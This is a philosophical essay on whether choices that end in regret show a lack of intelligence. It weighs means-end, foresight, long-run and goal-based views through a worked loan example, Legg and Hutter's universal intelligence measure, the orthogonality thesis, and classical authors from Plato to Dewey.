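# Can a short-sighted or narrow intelligence count as intelligent if its choices end in regret?

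## The argument from regret and the terms it uses

Intelligence has no standard definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers, and identified three features that many of them share. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent (anything that chooses between actions, whether a person, an animal or a machine) interacting with its surroundings, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. These features leave open what counts as success, since a person can achieve a goal and years later regret having pursued it.

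According to the argument from regret, a plan that its maker comes to regret was not an intelligent plan, and an agent that sees only the near future, or only a single goal, is not fully intelligent. The common reply is that intelligence is skill in reaching whatever goals one has, and that regret is a sign of bad luck or changed goals. The two sides apply different standards, and the dispute involves four of them: skill in finding means, foresight, long-run results, and judgement of goals.

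The argument comes up in ordinary discussion, such as the comments under *a belief propagation graph*, a post by the user Dmytry on the forum LessWrong. One commenter remarked that humans have "a noted habit of trashing things and later regretting having done so". Someone replied that humans are a borderline case of intelligence, and that the more intelligent among them do this less because they predict better. Another commenter objected that it takes a smart person to do something really stupid, since dull people seldom carry out large plans.

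### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has two premises and two conclusions.

1. Intelligence is the ability to choose the actions that lead to the best outcomes.
2. A plan that its maker regrets led to an outcome that the maker ranks below another that was available.
3. So the plan was not an intelligent plan.
4. An agent that regularly makes such plans is not an intelligent agent either.

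Step 1 is a definition, and nobody can prove a definition of this sort. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, handles this difficulty with a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap thought it made little sense to ask whether a scientific replacement for an everyday concept is right or wrong, and that one should ask instead whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. He gave four tests: closeness to everyday use, exactness, usefulness for stating general laws, and simplicity. Step 1 is simple and close to everyday use, but it is not exact, because "best" is ambiguous. It could mean best in fact or best as far as anyone could tell beforehand, and best by the ranking the agent had when it chose or by the one it has now.

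Step 2 concerns the actual outcome and how the agent ranks outcomes afterwards. Step 3 therefore follows only if "best" in step 1 means best in fact and by that later ranking. Someone who takes "best" to mean "best on the evidence, by the goals the agent had at the time" can accept both premises and still reject step 3.

Psychologists mostly treat regret as an emotion of self-blame that comes from comparing one's situation with the better one that a different choice would have brought. Under that definition, step 2 is nearly true by definition, but people's actual feelings don't always fit it. In two studies with 336 participants each, reported in *Regret and Other Emotions Related to Decision-Making*, Matarazzo, Abbamonte and colleagues (2021) gave people short scenarios about a woman facing a career decision and asked what she would be feeling. Participants ascribed strong regret to her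 after a free choice only if things turned out badly, but after a forced choice they did so even if things turned out well. Guesses about a fictional character are weak evidence of what people feel in their own lives. Still, if the participants were even roughly right, people can feel regret when they had no other option.

*Once bitten, twice shy* points out that people can regret missing a better outcome they have only imagined, and what they imagine may never have been available. So the argument needs a thinner sense of regret that doesn't require the emotion, only a correct judgement, looking back, that another available option would have turned out better by one's own present ranking.

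There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4, because step 3 is about a plan and step 4 is about an agent. "Intelligent" may describe either of these, or a single act. Selling the car today is an act, while selling it, moving to the city and taking the job there is a plan. If an agent's intelligence is an ability, as in most of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected, then one failure shows little about it, just as one missed penalty shows little about a footballer. A long run of failures shows more, but how much depends on what the agent attempted. A surgeon who takes the hardest cases will lose more patients than a colleague who turns them away. Chen recounts Carnap's finding that scholars quarrelling over probability had two different concepts in mind, degree of confirmation and relative frequency in the long run, and that neither could replace the other. Some quarrels over regret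 look similar, in that one person is judging the plan and the other the agent.

The collection by Legg and Hutter has a definition that loosely fits each of the four standards. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines intelligence as "skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life", which is close to skill in finding means. J. P. Das speaks of planning one's behaviour with an end in view, which is at least related to foresight. So is Chen's own proposal, which combines accurate prediction of the future with the ability to benefit from it. Kevin Warwick's definition, "mental ability to sustain successful life", emphasises results. Alfred Binet, a founder of intelligence testing, thought the fundamental faculty was judgement, though he meant practical good sense and said nothing about choosing what to live for. Taken strictly, the four views disagree about the argument's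 steps as follows.

- People who judge by means-end skill, the ability to find actions that achieve a given goal, whatever the goal is, accept step 1 only for the goals and evidence the agent had when it chose, and so deny that step 3 follows from regret alone.
- People who judge by foresight, the ability to predict the later consequences of an action and let them guide the choice, accept step 3 when the maker could have predicted the outcome and deny it otherwise.
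- People who judge by long-run results accept all four steps and care most about step 4, because luck counts for less over a lifetime of plans than over one.
- People who judge an agent by its goals accept step 1 if the best outcomes are those worth wanting, and deny step 3 wherever the regret itself is foolish, as when an official regrets having refused a bribe.

The dispute over goals is mainly about final goals. A final (or terminal) goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Both sides agree that an intelligent agent can revise its instrumental goals when they no longer serve its other goals. Many people who equate intelligence with means-end skill also hold the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Their opponents tend to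 draw on two older ideas, prudence and practical wisdom. Prudence is due care for one's own good over one's whole life, and practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, is good deliberation combined with good ends.

### Short-sighted and narrow

The argument is directed at short-sighted agents and narrow ones, which are easy to confuse. An agent is short-sighted if it considers only the near consequences of its choices. It is narrow if it is competent at few kinds of task, or if few goals guide it. A stamp collector who spends thirty years and all their spare money completing a set is narrow but far-sighted, while someone with many skills and interests who never thinks past the weekend is broad but short-sighted.

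The argument from regret works much better against the second person than against the first, the collector. Step 2 is about how the person making the choice ranks the outcomes, and an agent with a single goal ranks them by that goal alone. If the collector wants only stamps, he will not regret the friends he lost, however much other people pity him. He can regret losing them only if he also wanted friends, or comes to want them. The argument therefore fails against narrow goals as long as those goals don't change, and anyone who thinks the collector is unintelligent needs another reason.

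Narrow competence is more vulnerable to the argument from regret, because an agent that is good at only a few tasks will do the others badly by its own standards. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter count narrowness against an agent directly, without appealing to regret. They take intelligence to be the ability to deal with a range of possibilities that nobody could wholly anticipate, so handling one fixed and known environment is not enough.

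Short-sightedness comes in degrees, and if any amount of it disqualified an agent from counting as intelligent, no human would qualify. An agent's horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences, and human horizons vary with the task. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) puts the range of human planning at milliseconds to decades, with retirement saving and career-long research programmes at the far end. It also lists familiar lapses, including a systematic preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later, but treats them as bounded, and adds that institutions extend the collective horizon across centuries through precedent and norms.

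### The loan

A lender offers a borrower 10 units now in return for giving up 3 units a year for five years, starting a year from now. The units measure whatever the borrower cares about. If later units count as much as earlier ones, the borrower gains 10 and gives up 15, a net loss of 5.

Few people add up plainly. Most care somewhat less about a cost the longer it is delayed, and economists represent this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a benefit or cost for each period of delay. With a factor of *d*, the loan is worth

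10 − 3(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + *d*⁴ + *d*⁵).

| | No discounting | Factor 0.95 | Factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost, year 1 | 3 | 2.85 | 2.40 |
| Cost, year 2 | 3 | 2.71 | 1.92 |
| Cost, year 3 | 3 | 2.57 | 1.54 |
| Cost, year 4 | 3 | 2.44 | 1.23 |
| Cost, year 5 | 3 | 2.32 | 0.98 |
| Worth of the loan | −5 | −2.9 | +1.9 |

The right choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.87, where the five discounted payments add up to 10. An agent with a factor of 0.8 should borrow, while one with a factor of 0.95 should refuse. Both foresee every payment and calculate correctly, so anyone who calls one of them less intelligent must be objecting to its discount factor.

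The factor of 0.8 may stand for a belief that the debt has a one-in-five chance of lapsing each year. That belief may be false, and holding it may be a failure of prediction. But if 0.8 is only how much the agent cares about next year, it can't be true or false.

An agent may take the loan because it fails to foresee a cost, or because it foresees the cost and doesn't care. An onlooker who sees only that the agent took the loan can't tell which. Suppose an agent discounts nothing but knows of only the first three payments. It calculates 10 − 9 = +1 and borrows, just as the agent with a discount factor of 0.8 does. Showing both agents the full contract would distinguish them. The agent that failed to foresee the last two payments will now want to return the money, while the one that didn't care about them will keep it, because it already knew the terms.

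A constant discount factor, however low, at least keeps an agent's choices consistent over time. If the 0.8 borrower hears of the offer a year ahead, he multiplies every entry by 0.8 once more and still wants the loan, now at +1.5. Someone who weighs everything in the future at 0.6, however near or far it is, can change his mind. A year before the offer, both the loan and the repayment lie in the future, so he values the deal at 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3 and resolves to refuse. On the day of the offer, the 10 units are immediate, so he values it at 10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1 and borrows. Such an agent is time-inconsistent, meaning that its ranking of the same dated options reverses merely because time has passed. We can fault him without objecting to how much he cares about the future, because he acts against his own earlier resolution despite having learned nothing new.

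### Three sources of regret

People can regret different things about a decision. Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002), in *Regret in Decision Making*, proposed that regret has two core components, one from comparing outcomes and one from blaming oneself for a poor choice. Connolly and Reb, in *Regret in Cancer-Related Decisions*, distinguish regret about the choice, its outcome and the process of making it. A patient whose cancer returns after the smaller of two operations may wish she had chosen the larger, even though everything her doctors knew favoured the smaller. Another patient may recover fully and still blame herself for letting someone rush her decision.

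The argument from regret needs only two terms. Outcome regret is wishing that things had turned out differently. Decision regret is judging that one should have chosen differently, given what one knew or could have known.

Regret may come from bad luck, a foreseeable mistake, or a change in what the agent wants. In the loan example, any of these could leave the borrower at −2.9, whereas refusing the loan would have left them at 0.

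The first case is a nurse with a discount factor of 0.95, who would normally refuse to borrow. Her hospital holds a draw and pays off whatever debt remains after the second year for three nurses in four. She comes out at +4.4 if she wins and −2.9 if she loses. The expected value is +2.6, so she borrows, but she loses the draw. She has outcome regret. If she is clear-headed, she has no decision regret and would borrow again at the same odds. Part of what she feels may be disappointment rather than regret. *Once bitten, twice shy* follows the usual practice of reserving "disappointment" for the comparison with a better outcome that the *same* choice might have brought, which here is having the debt paid off.

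A shopkeeper, also with a factor of 0.95, reads only the first page of the contract, which lists three payments. He calculates +1.9 and signs. The other two payments are on the second page. Decision regret is appropriate here because he could have known about them, and by the ranking he already held, he should have refused. The argument from regret is most convincing in a case like this. Even people who judge only by means-end skill will agree that he chose badly, since he was holding the information he needed to find the better action.

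The last borrower is a student with a factor of 0.8. She reads both pages, foresees all five payments, values the loan at +1.9 and signs. In the third year she has a child, and later years begin to matter to her almost as much as the present one. With her new factor of 0.95, the loan was worth −2.9 on the day she signed. Everything went as she had predicted. She may well say "I should have refused, and I knew enough to refuse", which has the form of decision regret, but the "should" depends on a ranking she did not hold when she signed. Signing was correct by the ranking she held then. Decision regret therefore does not prove a mistake until we settle which ranking to use. This is even harder if the agent knows beforehand that its ranking will change, like the imagined cup maker in *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* that will want paperclips from New Year's Day.

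Step 2 is true of all three borrowers, but only the shopkeeper did worse than he could have, given his goals and information. So Step 3 as stated is too strong for anyone who does not already judge by results. Step 4 may be somewhat more defensible, because repeated regret is less likely to be due to bad luck. The chance of a nurse losing five such draws in a row is roughly one in a thousand, so if it happened, we would start to suspect her estimate of the odds. But repetition does not rule out changes of goal. A person whose wants change every few years can regret every loan she takes without misjudging what any of them would bring.

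## The view that intelligence is skill in finding means

The student who had a child in the third year of her loan had misjudged nothing when she signed, so people who judge intelligence by skill in finding means see no fault in her choice. Their reasoning goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. He opposed the old view that reason and passion struggle for control of a person and that reason deserves to win. Mattey traces that view to the ancient Greeks in *Of the influencing motives of the will*.

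Hume denied that reason and passion (his word for desires and emotions) could conflict in this way. In a passage of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, available at Hume Texts Online, he argued that nothing can be contrary to reason unless it refers to truth. Judgements refer to truth but desires don't, so a desire can be unreasonable only because of a judgement that comes with it. Hume found two ways this can happen. A person may be moved by a false belief that something exists, or may misjudge causes and effects and so choose means insufficient for the end.

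The shopkeeper who read one page of his contract wanted a loan with three payments, but no such loan was on offer. Someone who borrows 10 units to buy a van that costs 20 has chosen insufficient means. The student made neither mistake, so on Hume's account her choice was not contrary to reason.

Hume also held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater good, even while acknowledging that it is the lesser. The acknowledgement matters because someone who mistakes the lesser good for the greater has a false belief, which Hume already accepts can be criticised as contrary to reason. The borrower with a discount factor of 0.8 can agree that she is giving up 15 units to get 10, and still prefer the 10 now. Hume did admire people whose calm, long-range desires prevail over their violent ones, and called this strength of mind. But he thought of it as one kind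 of desire prevailing over another, and did not think either was more reasonable.

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon took much the same position two centuries later. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) he held that reason is wholly instrumental, meaning that we can use it to work out how to reach our goals but not which goals to have. He and Allen Newell had earlier described intelligent behaviour as behaviour that is "appropriate to the ends of the system" and adapts to the demands of the environment, which takes the ends as given.

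### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) similarly takes intelligence to be roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Since this includes prediction, an intelligent agent in his sense can foresee the consequences of its actions, but it doesn't have to care about them. He distinguishes intelligence from rationality because some philosophers require a rational agent to have sensible preferences as well. Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday, may be irrational, but he could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

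Bostrom relies on this definition when he states the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He qualifies the thesis with the words "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent's goals also have to be connected to its decisions to count as its goals, and that takes some processing power. And a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

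In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis is false if taken literally. One counterexample is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become (roughly, a true statement which that being could not prove). Whether it can reach this goal depends on its own level of intelligence. Another is an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is, and so could hardly function. Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, and defends the thesis for the rest. He still allows impossible goals. An agent could sensibly try to disprove a basic rule of logic, and would soon see that this amounts to proving logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

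As an illustration, Armstrong lists scientists whose ethics varied widely, including the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. This is weak evidence, because Armstrong picked the names himself and the list can't rule out a moderate tendency for intelligent people to be kinder, or less kind, than others. But it does show that a highly intelligent person can lack decent goals.

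Armstrong has a better argument, which is that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient agent could ever pursue. They must also believe that a rich and highly motivated human society couldn't achieve that goal, because a society can itself be regarded as an agent, and that no amount of training or evolution could produce an efficient agent that has the goal. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, especially the one about societies, since people have organised themselves to pursue all sorts of things. He claims to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but not to have proved it.

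The thesis is close to Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn any number of facts without acquiring a new final goal. But Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. If some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent could still have desires strong enough to override them. A highly intelligent agent might also lack those beliefs. Or a system might have nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire and still be very good at pursuing a goal.

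### The paid paperclip maker

A thought experiment gives perhaps the clearest reason for separating skill from goals. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki article he edits with others on the AI Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would ask how many paperclips a given plan would produce and look for one that would produce more. We would also remember to eat, because we couldn't make paperclips if we starved.

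These are factual questions, and their answers don't depend on why anyone asks them. So an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could answer them just as well. Yudkowsky's weak conclusion is that such an agent is possible. His strong conclusion adds that the agent needs no blind spot or distortion in its thinking, and faces no difficulty beyond that of making paperclips. The argument covers only goals that someone could pursue for pay, which excludes impossible ones such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

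Yudkowsky argues that if studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a capable agent that cares only about paperclips will see this and study electromagnetism. He is responding to the possible objection that the paid person's curiosity and wide interests make her a better thinker than such an agent. Anyone who thinks the agent would make fewer paperclips because it neglected science is claiming to know a better way of making them than it does.

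The two makers still differ, because the paid one will stop if the money no longer makes the work worthwhile to her, while the other has nothing to weigh paperclips against. Opponents of the view see the paid maker's ability to stop as good judgement. Its defenders can answer that paperclips were only an instrumental goal for her, so stopping was more means-end reasoning. I think the defenders are right about this example, because she never has to question anything she wants for its own sake. The example leaves open whether an agent could reason about its final goals in some other way, and whether a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake would reliably keep that goal. Yudkowsky accepts that the thesis would be in trouble if agents had special difficulty keeping odd goals. He intends it as a claim about how minds work in practice, not as something true by definition.

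In an earlier essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) avoids the language of wanting altogether and describes an optimization process as one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". The optimizer he pictures has a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a utility function, which scores the outcomes. He doesn't think human minds are built this neatly. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer the future somewhere else. Natural selection is also an optimization process, but Yudkowsky stresses that it has no foresight at all, so a process can steer the future without seeing ahead. Anyone who equates intelligence with optimization alone must call natural selection intelligent, which is presumably one reason Bostrom's definition includes prediction and planning.

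A commenter named Roko objected that some agents are not optimizers, such as a program that switches the world back and forth between state A and state B forever. Someone replied that this program perfectly maximizes a utility function that scores alternating as 1 and everything else as 0. Roko answered that if we may score whole histories, every agent trivially maximizes something.

The means-end view faces a serious difficulty if we infer an agent's goals from whatever it does, because then nobody ever chooses badly, and the shopkeeper must have wanted to pay for five years. The view needs an independent way to identify those goals. Armstrong suggests that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By this test, the shopkeeper wanted a profitable loan, since he would have refused the same contract if he had read both pages.

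### A formula for achieving goals

Legg and Hutter, whose collection of definitions came up earlier, have turned the view into mathematics. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin with the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, which may be as small as a game of tic-tac-toe. The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's task is always to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward. An agent's intelligence, written Υ, is then

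Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ means that we work out the product for each environment and add up the results. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could describe, provided its total reward can never exceed 1. There are infinitely many of these, and some involve chance.

*V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, averaged over whatever chance is involved.

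*K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter can't give infinitely many environments equal weight. They favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, so Legg and Hutter consider using Occam's razor part of intelligence.

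A toy example shows how the sum works with three environments: a button that gives a reward immediately, a task where the larger reward comes one step later, and chess. The program lengths and most of the rewards are invented, and real programs would be far longer. Each cell gives the agent's expected reward multiplied by the environment's weight.

| | Button (3 bits, weight 1/8) | Delayed reward (5 bits, weight 1/32) | Chess (8 bits, weight 1/256) | Total |
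|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that plans ahead | 1 × 1/8 = 0.1250 | 0.33 × 1/32 = 0.0104 | 0.1 × 1/256 = 0.0004 | 0.1358 |
| Agent that takes the next reward | 1 × 1/8 = 0.1250 | 0.06 × 1/32 = 0.0020 | 0 | 0.1270 |
| Chess specialist | 0 | 0 | 0.9 × 1/256 = 0.0035 | 0.0035 |

The specialist comes last by a long way. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. The agent that can't plan ahead also loses, but only by about 6 per cent in this example. How much a short-sighted agent loses in the full measure depends on how many of the simple environments give rewards late. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Veness accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this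 makes it hard to build a practical test.

The weights have also drawn criticism. *Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that program lengths depend somewhat on the computer that runs the programs, so a different choice of computer can change which of two agents scores higher. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. However, an agent that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, scores higher under any positive weights.

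### Luck and late rewards

Legg and Hutter distinguish intelligence from success. They imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering yes and loses it for answering no. After a dozen rounds, an intelligent player will say yes every time. But the player doesn't know that anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round will be shot. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the most intelligent choice, given what the player knows.

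The dim player does collect more reward in that environment, and the formula counts it. But a program that describes the game with the hidden shooting must include the exception, so it is longer than one for the ordinary game. If the exception takes ten extra bits, the deadly game counts about a thousandth as much as the ordinary one. The intelligent player therefore gains far more score in the ordinary game than it loses in the deadly one. So the measure doesn't support step 3 of the argument from regret, which infers from one regretted outcome that the plan was unintelligent.

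Agents are harder to compare when rewards are delayed. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another spends 80 rounds exploring, earning an average of 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. Their totals are equal after 640 rounds, and after 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count.

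The usual solution is a discount factor like the one in the loan example. Legg and Hutter consider this but reject it for two reasons. First, a factor of 0.95 means that an agent in effect looks about 20 rounds ahead, and for any such limit there is some task that requires looking further. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Second, they want a single definition of intelligence, and each choice of discount factor would give a different one. They look more favorably on a discount that falls with the square of the delay, under which an agent looks ahead roughly in proportion to its age, as people perhaps do. In the end they use no discount. The total reward in each environment is at most 1, and it may come early or late. If early rewards matter more in some task, the rewards themselves have to reflect that.

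An agent that can't plan ahead therefore loses score wherever the better reward comes later. Legg and Hutter's example is a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest, which earns a small reward, or climb, which earns nothing until it slides down in the next round and earns much more. All the rewards halve from one round to the next. An agent that rests for ever collects 1/16 in total, while one that climbs whenever it can collects 1/3, over five times as much. Looking two rounds ahead is enough to find the better policy. (These are the rewards in the middle column of the table.)

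Nothing in Legg and Hutter's formula marks a goal as foolish. An environment that rewards collecting stamps counts as much as one that rewards curing malaria if the programs that describe them are equally long. The only goal they explicitly exclude is that of an agent that controls its own reward and sets it to the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They exclude it because it would make the measure meaningless, and they don't discuss whether it would be a bad way to live.

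### The verdict on the loan

The agent that knew of only three payments borrowed because its prediction was wrong. Under Bostrom's definition, that is a defect of intelligence if the agent could have found the missing information. The agent with the factor of 0.8 made no such mistake, so its indifference to later years isn't a defect of intelligence, though it may be a defect of some other kind.

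Legg and Hutter's formula gives this verdict only if we choose the rewards carefully. Suppose the rewards are the plain units of the loan. (The required rescaling to between 0 and 1 doesn't affect the comparison.) Then both borrowers end up at −5, and the indifferent borrower loses as much score as the one who failed to foresee the consequences. If the indifferent borrower's rewards already include her discount factor, she ends up at +1.9 and chose correctly. Legg and Hutter's framework allows either choice of rewards.

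The formula therefore measures how well an agent pursues rewards that somebody else has set, which takes willingness as well as skill. A brilliant agent that cared only about paperclips might ignore every other reward and score badly. To measure skill alone, we would have to reward the agent with something it already wants, as the alien did.

### The brilliant self-destroyer

The standard objection to the means-end view is that it is wrong about people who are skilled at ruining their own lives. An engineer might set out to lose her savings, her health and her friends. She plans carefully, foresees every loss, gets round the relatives who try to stop her, and succeeds completely. She is highly intelligent on the means-end view, but many people would say that nobody who does this to herself can be intelligent.

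The objection needs someone who wants ruin above everything else and goes on wanting it even when she knows all the facts. We rarely meet such people. Most people who wreck their lives also want things that the wreckage takes from them. A man who drinks heavily may want the drink less than he wants to see his children grow up. If so, his drinking is a bad choice by his own ranking, and defenders of the view can say so. Our sense that the engineer must be confused may come from ordinary cases like his, in which there really is some confusion. If her plan includes destroying her own mind, she also falls under Bostrom's exception for minds that want to be stupid, and she is intelligent only until the plan succeeds.

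For the remaining cases, defenders reply that "intelligent" is not a word of praise. Yudkowsky says that the orthogonality thesis only describes which minds are possible, and that saying a paperclip maximizer could exist does not endorse its goal. Defining "intelligent" to exclude such an agent would not make the agent less powerful. Armstrong thinks "intelligence" has too many connotations and "efficiency" would be a better term, but he keeps the usual word because it is well established. Ordinary usage partly supports them, since we call a forger clever without approving of forgery.

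I think this is a good answer to the charge that the view endorses self-destruction, but it is less convincing as a claim about what the word means. People who call a decision intelligent usually mean to recommend it, so the view does worse than some of its rivals on Carnap's test of closeness to everyday use. It does better on usefulness. Bostrom chose his definition to predict what different systems would do, and for that it helps to know separately how well an agent plans and what it is aiming at. The engineer's relatives need to know both to guess her next move, but a friend wondering whether to follow her example needs to know something else. Critics such as Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon hold that general intelligence also includes the ability to reflect on one's goals.

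The engineer may also come to regret what she did. Defenders would then ask whether she had changed, like the student, or had mispredicted something, perhaps her own feelings. If she cared at the time about how poverty would feel, and could have found out that she would hate it, her plan rested on a false belief, and even Hume would allow us to call it unreasonable.

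## The view that intelligence requires foresight

People who judge intelligence by foresight would fault the shopkeeper, and they would fault the engineer if she never asked how poverty would feel. They would excuse the nurse. The student is harder for them to judge because she foresaw the later payments but gave them little weight, and they want predictions to guide a choice as well as inform it.

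### Plato's art of measurement

Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924) probably contains the oldest statement of this view. Socrates takes up the common opinion that people often know what is best but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. He argues that people call such pleasures bad because of the disease and poverty that follow, not because of the enjoyment itself. Similarly, they approve of surgery and hard training, which hurt, for the health they bring. So someone "overcome by pleasure" accepts a greater evil in exchange for a smaller good, and Socrates finds it absurd that anyone would do this knowingly.

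He explains that nearness distorts our judgement. The same object looks larger, and the same sound seems louder, from close by than from far away. If our welfare depended on choosing large things and avoiding small ones, we would need an art of measurement to protect us from appearances. We need to measure pleasures and pains for the same reason. Plato adds that appearances often make us "change our minds" about what we have chosen, and the Greek verb also means "to regret".

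Socrates concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, and that nobody willingly pursues what he believes to be bad. At the end of Plato's dialogue, he says he prefers Prometheus (roughly "forethought") to his brother Epimetheus (roughly "afterthought"), both characters in a fable that Protagoras told earlier.

Socrates also insists that an immediate pleasure differs from a later one only in how much pleasure or pain it involves. By this measure, the loan is worth −5 to everyone, and a borrower with a discount factor of 0.8 is under an illusion about its value.

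The comparison with eyesight suits the shopkeeper better than the student, because someone who mistakes a distant tower for a small one has a false belief, and the student believes nothing false. Hume's account allows for people like her, but Socrates has to deny that they exist. His denial depends on the assumption that people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain, which can be measured on a single scale. Scholars disagree about whether he believes this or only borrows it from the crowd he is arguing against. Without that assumption, a person can measure today and next year correctly and still care less about next year.

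Part of Plato's diagnosis still holds despite the objection, since people can have false beliefs about the size of something distant. A drinker may know that he will have a hangover and still underestimate how bad it will feel, because the evening is more vivid to him than the next morning.

### Shifting debts and sly dealing

Thomas Hobbes discusses short-sightedness in the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) on intellectual virtues and their defects. He uses "prudence" in a narrower sense than the one introduced earlier, to mean the ability to notice how things could serve one's plans, which he thinks people learn from experience and remembering what followed in similar cases. Prudence becomes craft when a person adds dishonest means. Hobbes calls a poorer kind of craft "shifting", which means escaping a present trouble by entering a greater one, as when a man robs one person to pay another.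 He derives its Latin name, *versutia*, from *versura*, which he explains as borrowing at interest to pay interest already due.

Suppose the shopkeeper can't find the 3 units for his fourth payment and borrows them for a year at 50 per cent. If he repays each loan with a new one on the same terms, he owes 4.5 units after one year, 6.75 after two and just over 10 after three, as much as the whole original loan. Each loan solves his immediate problem, and it takes some talent to keep finding lenders. Hobbes calls shifting "a shorter-sighted craft", so the shifty man still has a skill, though an inferior one.

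Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) separates skill from prudence more sharply. Kant thinks that, purely as skill, a physician's instructions for healing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth, because each achieves its purpose perfectly. He defines prudence as skill in choosing the means to one's own greatest well-being. In a footnote he divides it into worldly prudence, which is skill in influencing other people so as to use them for one's aims, and private prudence, which is the insight to combine all those aims to one's own lasting advantage. He calls someone who has only worldly prudence "clever and sly, but on the whole imprudent".

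A short-sighted salesman talks every customer into buying more than they need. He meets his target each month, but after two years nobody will buy from him. No single sale was a failure, so the fault appears only when we consider his aims together and over time.

Kant gives the foresight view only limited support, however, because he still calls the sly man "clever". Aristotle also distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom. Both can be quoted equally well for the claim that people need foresight and for the claim that foresight is different from intelligence. Kant's prudence is also still a skill in finding means, and he can demand it of everyone only because he assumes that everyone naturally wants to be happy.

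### Acting with an aim

The American philosopher John Dewey came closer to defining intelligence as foresight. In *Aims in Education*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he argues that acting with an aim and acting intelligently are the same thing. Wind that moves desert sand has a result but no aim. Bees are a closer case because each of their actions prepares for the next. They build cells, the queen lays eggs in them, and the bees keep the eggs warm and feed the young. But bees would have the main ingredient of an aim only if they foresaw the result.

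According to Dewey, anticipation prompts an agent to look for the available means and likely obstacles, suggests an order in which to use the means, and lets the agent compare alternatives. For example, people who know that stagnant water breeds mosquitoes, and that mosquitoes may carry disease, can deal with the water before anyone falls ill.

He holds that intelligence comes in degrees and varies from one activity to another. A man is stupid just to the extent that he doesn't know the probable consequences of what he is doing. He is imperfectly intelligent if he settles for looser guesses than the situation needs and trusts to luck. This standard is reasonable because it requires only knowledge of probable consequences and as much care as the situation needs. By this standard, the nurse did not have to foresee the draw, but the shopkeeper should have turned the page, which would have taken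 him a minute and saved him two payments.

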